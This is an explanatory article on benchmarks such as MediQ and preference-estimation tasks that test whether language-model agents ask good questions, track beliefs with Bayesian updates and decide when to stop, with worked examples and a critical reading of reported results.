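# Benchmarks that test whether language-model agents ask for missing information and update their beliefs

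## What does it mean to track a belief while asking questions?

An agent built on a language model often starts a task without all the facts it needs. For example, a patient might mention a cough but not the medicines they take. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that deliberately withhold such facts and let the agent ask for them. The agent questions a simulated user, a program or language model that plays the patient, shopper or customer and answers from a record the agent cannot see.

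*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes one such conversation, a support call about a car. The customer first says that the brakes have been giving trouble and that repeated checks have not found the cause. Many faults could explain this. A language model, acting as the technician, asks whether the problem affects the movement of the wheels (no), whether it concerns the braking system overall (yes), whether brake fluid is leaking (no), whether the pads have worn out (no), whether the pedal feels spongy (yes) and whether the brake lines contain air or are damaged (no). It then suggests an overflow of brake fluid, which is the fault in the customer's record.

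The call draws on three skills, and an agent can have one without the others. Question selection is choosing what to ask next. The technician's question about the braking system was weak because a customer who has just complained about brakes will almost certainly say yes. The agent's belief is how much support it gives each candidate, and belief tracking is revising that belief after every reply. Once the customer has denied a leak, a leak should lose nearly all its support and the other candidates should gain. A technician who asks about leaks again two turns later has failed to track the belief, even if the question was sensible the first time. The stopping decision is whether to ask again or give a final answer. Six questions were enough in that the diagnosis matched the record, but none of them was about the fluid level, so it is unclear how much of the diagnosis came from the replies.

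### The problem in mathematical form

The standard model for problems of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Operations researchers developed it, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explained it for an AI audience in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot has to work out where it is from what it sees, and decide whether to head for its goal or go and read a sign first.

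In a questioning test, the hidden state is the fact the agent must find out. The actions are the questions it may ask and the final answers it may give. The observation after each question is the user's reply. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the hidden state, and some versions also subtract a small amount from it for each question.

In symbols the process is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). S is the set of possible hidden states, A the set of actions and Ω the set of possible observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. O(o | s, a) is the probability of hearing reply o after action a if the true state is s. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, hold the hidden state fixed for the length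 of a conversation, and then T drops out: asking about the brakes does not change them. (Telling a customer to top up the fluid would, and a fuller model of a real support call would need T back.)

The belief b is a probability distribution over S. A single best guess would be too little to act on. An agent that gives worn pads 95% and an agent that gives them 30%, with the rest spread thinly, have the same best guess, and only the second has much reason to keep asking. After action a and reply o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each candidate s:

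b′(s) = O(o | s, a) · b(s) / Σ O(o | r, a) · b(r), where the sum runs over every candidate r in S.

This formula multiplies each candidate's old support by the probability of this reply if that candidate were true, then divides by the total so that the numbers again add up to one. A candidate with zero support therefore stays at zero whatever the user says. This does no harm in tests where the hypothesis set S is closed, meaning that the agent receives the list of candidates. In tests where S is open, the agent must think of the candidates itself, and a fault it never thought of cannot gain support until the agent adds it to the list.

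Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which computes the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to pick an action. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team as *Reducing Belief Deviation*, applies this division to language models and calls the two parts belief tracking (BT) and action selection (AS). Neither scheme has a separate component for stopping, because a final answer is just another action. Agents that search documents follow the same loop. In *SeekerGym* (2026), the agent issues a query, receives passages, updates its belief, and then continues or stops.

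In a POMDP, a correctly computed belief captures everything that past questions and replies reveal about the hidden state. A language-model agent instead keeps the whole transcript and has no explicit belief. *Reducing Belief Deviation* therefore distinguishes an ideal reasoner, which applies Bayes' rule exactly, from the model's imperfect updating, which is only implicit in its written reasoning or internal activations. Testers can ask the agent to write down its probabilities. This belief readout is easy to score, but it may not match whatever determines the agent's next question.

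### What a question is worth

Entropy puts a number on how uncertain a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

The unit is the bit. An agent that is certain has an entropy of 0, and one that is evenly split between two candidates has an entropy of 1. The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the entropy the agent can expect to have after the reply, averaged over the possible replies. Hu and colleagues show that the calculation collapses to something simple for a yes/no question whose answer depends only on which candidate is true. If p is the current probability of a "yes", then

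gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

So a question's value depends only on how evenly it splits the belief. Suppose four faults, A to D, could explain a complaint, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of this belief is about 1.85 bits. The agent can ask one of three questions.

| The answer is "yes" for | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Information gain |
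|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.4 | A 1.0 | B 0.50, C 0.33, D 0.17 | 0.97 bits |
| A and D | 0.5 | A 0.8, D 0.2 | B 0.6, C 0.4 | 1 bit |
| A, B, C and D | 1.0 | no change | cannot occur | 0 bits |

For the question that is true of A and D, a "yes" has probability 1 under those two faults and 0 under the others. After a "yes", Bayes' rule sets the other faults to 0 and divides the prior probabilities of A and D, 0.4 and 0.1, by their sum, 0.5. The new belief is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for D, with about 0.72 bits of uncertainty left. The question that is true of all four faults, like the technician's "is it the braking system?", can be polite and on topic, but it gains no information because the answer is "yes" whichever fault is present.

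Gaining more bits does not necessarily lead to more correct answers. If the agent may ask only one question and must then name a fault, asking about A alone and asking about A and D both leave it right 70% of the time, although the gains differ slightly. And if A and D call for the same repair, an agent that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 could still gain 0.72 bits by telling them apart, with no benefit to the customer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds its test, Ask2Decide, around this point. A solver computes how much each missing fact can change the best decision, and that determines whether the question was worth asking. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites a finding by Lee and colleagues that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision.

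The short formula also assumes that answers rule possibilities out with certainty. Hu and colleagues point out that the lack of a fever does not fully rule out COVID-19, and customers can likewise misjudge whether a pedal is spongy. Bayes' rule can handle this uncertainty if the agent has reasonable values for O. Suppose customers with fault A or D answer "yes" nine times in ten, and customers with B or C one time in ten. A "yes" then moves the belief to 0.72, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.18 for A, B, C and D, and the gain of the question falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. An agent that crosses out B and C after a "yes" has overreacted, and it is likely to misdiagnose the fault when it is B.

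### When to stop

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the stopping decision with a small puzzle. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen for the tiger, but each time it does, it loses 1 point and has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side.

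With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so the agent should listen. One growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door is still worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.97 and the value to about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls. If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five.

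The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of quality by itself. Stopping after two replies can be hasty or right, depending on how reliable the replies are, how burdensome another question would be, and how bad a wrong answer would be.

### Why the final answer is weak evidence

Most tests of language models put every relevant fact into the prompt. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual medical form, in which the model reads a full case history and a multiple-choice question and then picks an option. The model never has to choose a question, decide when to stop asking, or reconsider its belief after a surprising reply. The test measures medical knowledge and careful reading. Its result, called the full-information score, is a useful ceiling for the interactive version, but a model can score very well without any habit of asking. Li and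 colleagues found that the models they tested, when not given the option to ask a follow-up question, always answered on partial facts and never asked for more.

Letting the agent ask questions does not fully solve the problem, because it can reach the right answer without using the replies. Multiple-choice options can themselves reveal a lot about the answer. In the 2024 results, GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, chose correctly 36.7% of the time when it saw only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. Random guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time.

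The 2026 paper by Zou and colleagues includes a more direct check. They trained an agent on medical interviews with an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on the final answer, then replaced everything the simulated patient said with "Unknown". The agent's score fell from 61 to 55.5. The patient's answers had therefore accounted for 5.5 points, and the rest came from the opening description, the options and what the model already knew. *Seen Is Set in Stone* cites a related result by Engländer and colleagues, whose agents often didn't use helpful information they found in their environment.

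A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, since an agent can ask good questions and still fail at the last step. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a film-recommendation task. When Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the questions and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash made the recommendation, the score was 11% lower than when Pro did both, so the loss came from the final step. *ALFA* (2025), a study of how to train models to ask better clinical questions, isolates the questioning by changing only the part of the agent that writes the questions and keeping fixed the parts that decide when to stop and what to answer.

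### From a parlour game to three tests

The game of twenty questions has posed this problem since at least the 1780s. One player thinks of something and the others try to identify it by asking yes/no questions. If every question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty questions can identify one object among 1,048,576. Researchers began testing language models on this problem rather late, because for years the benchmarks were mostly single-turn exams. In 2024 Hu and colleagues tested models on the game and on simplified medical and repair cases, and Li and colleagues turned existing medical exam questions into interviews. In 2025 Badola and colleagues introduced puzzles that a program scores by fixed rules.

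Three tests recur below. In MediQ, the agent starts with a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the hidden state is the correct answer to a multiple-choice medical question. In preference estimation, which Zou and colleagues adapted from the film task of Badola and colleagues, the hidden state is the set of weights a simulated user gives an item's attributes. The agent learns about these weights by asking which of two items the user prefers. Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues built the third, FloDial, as a collection of troubleshooting dialogues about cars and laptops for training support agents (*End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs*, 2021). Hu and colleagues later made it into a guessing game with 153 possible faults.

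## How does MediQ test clinical questioning?

Li and colleagues built MediQ from two existing collections of exam questions with answer keys. MedQA contains questions from the United States medical licensing exam, including 1,273 in its test set. CRAFT-MD has 140 dermatology cases, 100 from an online question bank and 40 written by clinicians. Each item has a paragraph about one patient, a question such as which treatment is best, and a short list of answer options.

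Li and colleagues turn an item into a consultation by giving the agent only part of the patient record. The agent starts with the patient's age, sex and chief complaint (the main reason for the visit), along with the question and the answer options. The simulated patient has the whole record, and the agent can learn the rest only by asking. The hypothesis set is closed because the agent sees every option from the start.

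The full record is a set of facts K = {k₀, k₁, …, kₙ}, where k₀ is the opening description. Some subset K* is enough to answer the question. Each reply adds facts to what the agent knows, and an ideal agent stops as soon as it has all of K*. Li and colleagues count the questions and check the final answer, and use both as proxies for the quality of the questions, which they considered hard to measure. They do not score progress towards K* directly.

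### The simulated patient

The scores mean little if the simulated patient makes things up, so Li and colleagues compared three ways of having GPT-3.5 play the patient. The Direct patient gets the record and the agent's question with no further instructions. The Instruct patient is also told to use only the record, and to say it cannot answer when the record contains nothing relevant. For the Fact-Select patient, a language model first splits the record into atomic facts, statements that each carry one piece of information. The patient then answers with at most two facts that fit the question.

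Factuality is the percentage of statements in the patient's replies that the record supports. To measure relevance, the researchers rewrote each atomic fact as a question, asked the patient the question, and computed how close in meaning the reply was to the original fact.

| Simulated patient | Factuality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-Select | 89.1 | 79.9 |
| Instruct | 62.8 | 78.6 |
| Direct | 55.9 | 75.5 |

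Li and colleagues used Fact-Select in all later experiments. It helps avoid some serious errors. In one case, the agent asked about recent medication changes, and the Direct patient claimed to have started insulin the week before, although the record listed no medication.

The factuality scores probably exaggerate the difference. The Direct patient often answered with a bare "yes", which can be true without matching any statement in the record. When annotators compared replies to 500 questions, they preferred Fact-Select 64% of the time, against 37% for Instruct and 36% for Direct, but they were told to mark down yes/no answers. The relevance scores are close together and cover only questions answerable from the record, because the researchers made each question from a fact in it.

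### One case, step by step

Li and colleagues divide the agent into five modules. Their prompts use the case of a 40-year-old woman who has had trouble falling asleep, little appetite and constant tiredness for six weeks. The question is which treatment is best, and the options are diazepam (a sedative), paroxetine (an antidepressant), zolpidem (a sleeping pill) and trazodone (an antidepressant that also makes people drowsy). The rest of her record consists of ten atomic facts. Among other things, she wakes early, feels hopeless and irritable, has lost 4 kg, and drinks a glass of wine in the evening instead of eating dinner.

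The initial assessment module runs once, before the agent asks any questions. The model assesses which medical specialty the case belongs to, what a doctor would need to know and what is missing, but does not give an answer yet. The sample output suggests depression as a possible diagnosis. Of the four options, it favours paroxetine or trazodone and gives little support to diazepam or zolpidem.

The abstention module then determines whether to stop. In the sample for this case, the model's confidence rating is "somewhat confident", which the prompt defines as meaning that one option looks more likely than the others but more information would still help. Whether that is enough to stop depends on a threshold the researchers set.

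If the agent continues, the question-generation module writes one short question. In the example, the question is what time the woman usually goes to bed. The simulated patient looks through the ten facts and returns the one that fits, which is that she goes to bed early but cannot fall asleep. The information-integration module adds the question and reply to a log, and the loop returns to the abstention module. Adding to the log involves no language model and computes no belief, so the model can revise the agent's belief only when it next reads the log.

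The bedtime question was a poor choice because the woman had already complained that she could not fall asleep, and her bedtime does not help the agent choose between paroxetine and trazodone. In a second turn, the agent could do better by asking about her interest in work. According to the record, it has declined, which strengthens the case for depression. Suppose the agent then asks whether depression runs in her family. None of the ten facts concerns her relatives, so the simulated patient replies that it cannot answer and tells the agent not to ask this again. Once the confidence rating passes the threshold, the decision-making module picks an option based on the log. The sample output for this step is trazodone.

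Most of the experiments vary the abstention module. In the simplest version, Basic, a single prompt lets the model either pick an option or ask a question. In the other versions, the model first reports its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 (Numerical), a yes or no (Binary), or a rating on a five-point scale (Scale). These reports give limited information about the model's beliefs because they record how sure it is but not which options it favours. Li and colleagues combined them with rationale generation, in which the model writes a reason before its rating, and self-consistency, in which it answers the same prompt several times and the system takes the average or the most common answer.

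### What the 2024 models scored

Li and colleagues also tested each model without a conversation to find out what asking questions adds. In the Full condition, the model reads the whole record, which gives the full-information score. In the Initial condition, it reads only the patient's age, sex and chief complaint. In the None condition, it gets the medical question and the answer options but no facts about the patient.

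The two interactive conditions, Basic and Best, start from the same facts as Initial. In Best, the agent rates its confidence on the five-point scale, writes a reason and repeats the rating three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Li and colleagues report, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Items | Model | Full | Initial | None | Basic | Best | Basic relative to Initial |
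|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Llama-3-8B | 68.1 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 45.8 | −36.5% |
| MedQA | Llama-3-70B | 84.7 | 58.5 | 46.3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | −5.8% |
| MedQA | GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 45.6 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 50.2 | −7.5% |
| MedQA | GPT-4 | 79.7 | 54.5 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 | +1.7% |
| CRAFT-MD | Llama-3-8B | 76.4 | 51.4 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 50.0 | −16.5% |
| CRAFT-MD | Llama-3-70B | 82.1 | 60.7 | 52.9 | 62.1 | 72.1 | +2.3% |
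| CRAFT-MD | GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 53.6 | 29.3 | 45.0 | 59.3 | −16.0% |
| CRAFT-MD | GPT-4 | 91.4 | 67.9 | 43.6 | 73.6 | 84.3 | +8.4% |

These results are out of date. The GPT-4 in the table is a version from April 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all four. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the best two answered 94.7% of the MedQA questions correctly when they had all the facts.

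The main finding is that models did worse in Basic than in Initial in five of the eight rows. This is unexpected, because a model that may ask questions can always decline and answer at once. Llama-3-8B had the largest drop, from 52.0% to 33.0% on MedQA, which is below the 40.4% it reached with no information about the patient. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on both sets. When Li and colleagues ran its CRAFT-MD test five times, its accuracy was always at least 52.1% in Initial and at most 47.1% in Basic.

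The exceptions included GPT-4, which did better on both sets when it could ask questions, and Llama-3-70B, which did better on CRAFT-MD. Most of these gains are within the margin of error, which is about ±1.4 points for MedQA and about ±4 for the much smaller CRAFT-MD. Of the six results for the older Llama-2 models, three went up and three went down.

Li and colleagues report an average relative loss of 11.3%, where a fall from 50% to 45% would count as a loss of 10%. The plain average of the last column is a loss of 8.8%. MedQA alone gives 12.0%, and weighting the two sets by their number of questions gives 11.4%, the closest match to the reported figure. The weakest model, Llama-3-8B, strongly affects all these averages. Without it, the plain average is a loss of only 2.8%.

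MediQ reports a 22.3% improvement for Best over Basic, which is also a relative figure. For GPT-3.5 on MedQA, the combination used to develop the system, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 50.2%, a relative gain of 19.0%. The average relative gain over all eight rows is 20.8%.

Li and colleagues also write that their best system closed 51.2% of the gap between Initial and Full, which is harder to reconcile with the table. The share of the gap closed is (Best − Initial) / (Full − Initial). For GPT-3.5 on MedQA, this is (50.2 − 45.6) / (55.8 − 45.6), or 45%. The other rows range from −39% for Llama-3-8B on MedQA, where even the best system did worse than answering at once, to 70% for GPT-4 on CRAFT-MD. The average is 25%, and only some of the models closed about half the gap. The 51.2% may come from a different run of the experiment.

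Researchers still cite the main finding in general terms. Yang and Wu (2026), for example, take it as a sign in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* that current models still struggle to seek information. The figures are from 2024, so they cannot show how current models perform, and GPT-4 was already an exception at the time.

### Why the option to ask lowered the scores

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-3.5's conversations about the MedQA cases. The record had no answer to many of its questions, and GPT-3.5 tended to repeat those questions despite being instructed not to. When the researchers deleted the unanswerable questions from the log, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. Deleting the repeated questions had the same effect. Deleting both kinds raised accuracy no further, probably because they were largely the same questions.

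The dialogue format also lowered accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed the repetitions and rewrote each conversation as a paragraph of plain statements, accuracy rose to 5.7 points above Basic and 2.3 points above Initial, in which the model asked no questions. The replies therefore contained useful facts that GPT-3.5 had failed to use in dialogue form, which is a weakness in belief tracking. GPT-3.5 also chose its questions poorly, since even the rewritten conversations gave a much smaller gain over Initial than the 10.2 points from the full record.

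The wording of the prompt may account for part of a loss as large as Llama-3-8B's. Confusing dialogue cannot be the whole explanation, because every model answered most cases in the Basic condition without asking any questions. Comparing Basic with Initial on only the cases where the model asked nothing would separate the two effects.

The remaining analyses examine how agents decide when to stop asking questions. Agents that had to report their confidence asked more questions than Basic agents and gave better answers. Raising the confidence required to answer lengthened the conversations and improved accuracy, until the additional questions became mostly irrelevant or repetitive. An agent that asked the same number of questions in every case lost accuracy when that number was high.

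Writing a reason first made the agent's ratings more cautious and more accurate. The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers, fell from 2.9 to 2.1. Self-consistency without a written reason made the results worse.

The reasons helped mainly by improving the questions. Agents that wrote reasons were no better at deciding when to ask than agents that did not, if the question-generation module did not receive those reasons. Accuracy rose once the module received them. In one example, the model noted that a patient had listed current medicines but had not mentioned any history of liver disease. It then asked specifically about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

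How much the conversation helped also depended on the case. On questions from Steps 2 and 3 of the licensing exam, which are more clinical, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 48.3%. In ophthalmology it rose from 18.2% to 45.5%, but those percentages match 2 and 5 correct answers out of 11, so they may rest on very few cases. In psychiatry and family medicine, the conversations sometimes left the agent more confused.

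### A version with a written belief

The 2024 agent never writes down how much support it gives each option, so an observer cannot see how a reply affects its beliefs. In the 2026 version of the test by Zou and colleagues, the agent keeps a support score between 0 and 1 for each of the four options, and every score starts at 0.5. After each question, the agent reads the reply and writes out all four scores again before it may ask another. A conversation lasts at most eight turns. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, plays the patient.

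In the sleep case, the woman might report that she has lost interest in her work. The agent could then raise paroxetine and trazodone to 0.7 and lower diazepam and zolpidem to 0.3. These scores add up to 2 because the agent may adjust each one independently, so they are not probabilities. The formulas for entropy and information gain apply only after the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, here to 0.35 for each antidepressant and 0.15 for each of the others. Rescaling can lose information, since four scores of 0.1 and four scores of 0.9 both become 0.25 each, though the two sets may mean different things.

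The four scores show the agent's beliefs, so an update can be scored by how far it moves the correct option ahead of the highest-scoring wrong one. But the prompt only lets the agent ask questions and update its scores, not stop early, so this version provides little information about how the agent decides when to stop.

The OpenAI reasoning model o4-mini (2025) scored 74.7 in this version without extra training. Two much smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39.0 and 35.3. Comparing these scores directly with the 2024 table would be misleading because the simulated patient, the prompts and the turn limit are all different.

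### Where the design is weakest

A doctor might well ask the woman in the sleep case about depression in her family. In MediQ the question is wasted, because the exam item doesn't mention her relatives. An agent can find out only what the examiner chose to include, so one that guesses what exam cases usually contain may beat one that asks what a clinic would need to know. The simulated patient also knows more than is realistic in some respects. The question-generation prompt invites the agent to ask for test and examination results, which many real patients could not recite.

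Some questions are incomplete even with the full text. For *Medmarks* (2026), physicians reviewed samples from four medical question sets, including MedQA, and found questions that nobody could answer as written because a photograph or a heart tracing was missing.

Later tests handle the missing answers in different ways. Yang and Wu have the model choose from a list of the case's hidden facts, so it gets an answer as long as any remain. They acknowledge that this is simpler than composing a question. *MedConsultBench* (2026) pairs a deterministic patient simulator with a set of necessary facts for each diagnosis. This set is roughly the K* that MediQ defines but does not score.

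Another weakness is that the answer options help models answer correctly without information from the patient. Given only the question and the options, the 2024 models scored 37% to 46% on MedQA and as much as 53% on CRAFT-MD, against 25% for guessing. According to Li and colleagues, always picking the option the model considered most common would have been right 33.7% of the time. In the 2026 version, Zou and colleagues found that an untrained model that normally scored 41.25 still scored 30.5 when the patient answered "Unknown" to every question.

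A raw MediQ score is therefore a poor measure of how much the conversation helped. The gain over Initial is a better measure. For the best 2024 system on MedQA, that gain ranged from −6.2 points with Llama-3-8B to 11.6 points with GPT-4.

Newer models also depend on the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their fourteen models complete questions from MedQA and two similar sets, and average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a question about the best treatment can have several defensible answers but only one matches the key. Li and colleagues list the multiple-choice format as a limitation of MediQ and add that open-ended questions would fit the same framework if suitable data existed.

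MedQA has also been public since at least 2021, so current models were probably trained on many of its items. This could be a bigger problem for MediQ than for an ordinary exam, because a model that recognises a case from the complaint and the options may have memorised the hidden record and not need to ask any questions.

To test whether models recognized exam questions they had seen before, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed them only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct each question. The strongest models reconstructed one question in four, though a model may also infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory does not seem to explain their high exam scores. But those exams gave the models all the facts. A MediQ agent that remembers a case gains more, because it can answer without asking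 for the missing facts. It also has more information from which to recognize the case than the answer options alone.

*Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ALFA, gets around this problem by building 302 new MediQ questions from consultations on r/AskDocs, a health forum on Reddit, instead of from exam items. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the questions, and two medical experts annotated them, agreeing 88.6% of the time. Experts and a language model also judged the agents' follow-up questions directly, whereas the original test relied on final answers and question counts. The new test questions are still multiple-choice and fairly easy. The agent chose the right option 73.5% of the time even when an untrained model with 3 billion parameters wrote the follow-up questions.

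## How do the preference-estimation tests work?

In preference estimation, the agent has to learn the user's weights, such as how much they care about a film's pace, almost entirely from the user's replies. Both the user and the films are invented, so the agent has little else to go on. A MediQ agent can also draw on medical knowledge, hints in the answer options and perhaps memories of the exam. The invented user's replies follow an exact rule, so anyone can calculate how useful a question was.

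### The film task

Badola and colleagues give every film a score on attributes such as pace, emotional intensity and soundtrack presence. The simulated user is a formula with one weight per attribute, a random number between 0 and 1 rounded to one decimal place. The user's satisfaction with a film is the weighted sum of its scores:

satisfaction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Suppose a user gives pace a weight of 0.9 and soundtrack a weight of 0.5, leaving other attributes aside. Film A scores 4 on pace and 2 on soundtrack, so its value to this user is 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.6. Film B scores 1 on pace and 6 on soundtrack, so its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.9. The user will always say they prefer A to B.

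The agent sees the scores of 20 films and asks the user ten questions, each of which must ask whether the user would rather watch one of these films than another. The user can reply "Yes", "No" or "No Preference". After the tenth reply, the agent receives 40 new films and recommends one. The number of questions is fixed, so the task does not test how well the agent decides when to stop asking. Combining 20 users with 50 sets of films gives 1,000 versions of the task.

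Some attributes of the 20 films are set to a minimum value, which makes it easier to find two films that differ in only a few attributes. Each film also has a limited total to divide among its attributes. Without this limit, one film could score highest on every attribute. Because no weight is negative, that film would suit every user, and the agent could recommend it without asking anything. The limit varies from film to film, however, so the film with the highest total is still a sensible guess before asking any questions.

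The score is the recommended film's rank in the user's true order of preference, rescaled. Badola and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, none of which is still current, and found a lot of room for improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score works out at about 84 out of 100, and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash's at about 67. Both figures are worked back from the experiment in which one model asked the questions and the other recommended a film, assuming the reported changes are relative. If the scale runs evenly from 0 for the worst film to 100 for the best, a random pick averages 50, and a score of 84 means the typical recommendation was about the seventh best of 40.

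### What one comparison reveals

Subtracting film B's scores from film A's in the example gives (3, −4). A "Yes" means that 3w₁ − 4w₂ > 0, so the user gives pace more than 4/3 times the weight of soundtrack. If the difference were (3, 2), A would be better on both attributes and every user with positive weights would say "Yes". The reply would be certain before the agent asked, so the information gain would be 0 bits.

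The possible pairs of weights form a square with sides of length 1. Each informative reply rules out everything on one side of a straight line through the corner where both weights are 0. The table follows the same user through four questions, assuming that every point in the square is equally likely at the start.

| A minus B | Reply | What the agent learns | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
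| (3, −4) | Yes | w₁/w₂ is above 1.33 | 37.5% |
| (1, −2) | No | w₁/w₂ is below 2 | 12.5% |
| (3, −5) | Yes | w₁/w₂ is above 1.67 | 5% |
| (3, 2) | Yes | nothing | 5% |

A comparison between two films can involve a real trade-off and still be uninformative, depending on what the agent already believes. After the first reply in the table, the agent knows that the ratio is above 1.33, so it would learn nothing from a pair with the difference (4, −4), which only tests whether the ratio is above 1.

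After three useful replies, the weights that remain possible form a thin wedge with its point at zero. More replies would make the wedge thinner but not shorter. For example, the weights (0.9, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.25) produce the same reply to every comparison, because halving all the weights halves both films' values and leaves their order unchanged. Yes/no comparisons can therefore fix the direction of the weight vector, meaning the proportions between the weights, but not its length. This doesn't affect the recommendation, since the proportions alone determine which film is best.

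With more attributes, the cuts become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and there are many more combinations of weights to separate. Eight attributes with eleven possible weights each allow about 214 million combinations, and ten yes/no replies can divide these into at most 1,024 groups. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) starts from the classical result that the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of attributes. An agent with ten questions can't determine all eight weights, but it may not need to, because six well-chosen yes/no questions are in principle enough to pick out one film among 40.

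### How a weak and a strong questioner differed

Badola and colleagues read conversations by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the sample they print, Flash-Lite first asked the user to compare the first two films in the table. From the reply, it concluded that the user liked four attributes and did not care for the other four. The reply shows only that the preferred film's advantages, weighted by how much the user cares about each attribute, outweigh its disadvantages in total, which is not enough to tell how the user feels about each of the eight attributes.

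Flash-Lite then inferred that the user clearly disliked films with a lot of dialogue, although the user had just preferred the film with much more of it. Later, to test the soundtrack, it chose two films that both had high soundtrack scores. Because the scores were nearly equal, the reply gave almost no information about that attribute's weight, but Flash-Lite drew a conclusion anyway. By the tenth question it seems to have settled on an answer, and it asked something at random.

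Gemini 2.5 Pro began with two films that were mostly alike, but one had more intellectual depth and the other a faster pace. This is close to the two-attribute case above, in which a reply has a clear meaning. The model's next question added emotional intensity. Unlike Flash-Lite, it reconsidered its earlier conclusions when a later reply did not fit them.

Even the stronger model inferred that the user probably disliked heavy dialogue, which is impossible in this simulation because the lowest possible weight, 0, means indifference. The comparison is more an illustration than a measurement, since the two models differ in general ability and the printed conversations are simplified samples. It can't show which of Flash-Lite's behaviors lowered its performance the most.

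### Making the agent write down the weights

A recommendation is a coarse test of belief tracking, because an agent with a poor estimate of the weights can still pick a good film. In *Reducing Belief Deviation*, Zou and colleagues therefore had the agent state its estimate of every weight with each question. The agent had up to ten turns and, in the standard setting, ten films to ask about. They also kept a recommendation version with at most five turns, in which only the user's favourite among the unseen films counted as correct.

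The same model could score very differently on the two versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the right film 83.0% of the time, but its written weights passed the accuracy threshold in only 16.7% of cases. The figures were 83.3% and 44.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and 27.7% and 23.7% for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Zou and colleagues note that the two larger models scored above 90 on puzzles where the agent can list the possible hypotheses and check them off, and suggest that continuous sets of hypotheses, like this one, are harder for them. That can't fully explain the gap, because the recommendation version has the same kind of hidden weights. The way the weights are scored explains part of it.

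Zou and colleagues (2026) split the task into two versions. In PE-F (F for "full"), every attribute counts in every comparison, as in the original task. PE-G (G for "gated") uses gated comparisons, in which the agent selects two films and two or three attributes, and the user judges the films on those attributes alone.

| | Film task | PE-F | PE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that count in a comparison | all | all (8 or 6) | 2 or 3, chosen by the agent |
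| Limit | 10 questions | 12 turns | 10 turns |
| Final output | one film | all the weights | all the weights |
| Score | rank of the film | size of the improvement over the starting guess | 1 if the improvement exceeds 0.03, otherwise 0 |

PE-G follows the same protocol as the 2026 version of MediQ. The agent asks questions in action rounds and revises its estimates in update rounds, starting from a guess of 0.5 for every weight. To ask a question, it writes only the numbers of the attributes and films it wants to compare, for example attributes 1, 4 and 6 and films 3 and 9. A program computes each film's weighted sum over those three attributes and replies "Yes", "No" or "Equal". The agent gets some of the geometry as advice in the prompt, which says to avoid pairs in which one film is better on every selected attribute and to include every attribute at some point.

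Gating makes each reply easier to interpret, but it also makes it easier to ask a useless question, one that compares two films with no trade-off between them. If each film is equally likely to be ahead on each attribute, a random pair has no trade-off half the time when two attributes count, a quarter of the time when three count, and less than 1% of the time when eight count. Choosing which films to compare therefore matters more in PE-G. In PE-F, almost any pair involves a trade-off, and the hard part is working out which of the eight attributes led to the reply.

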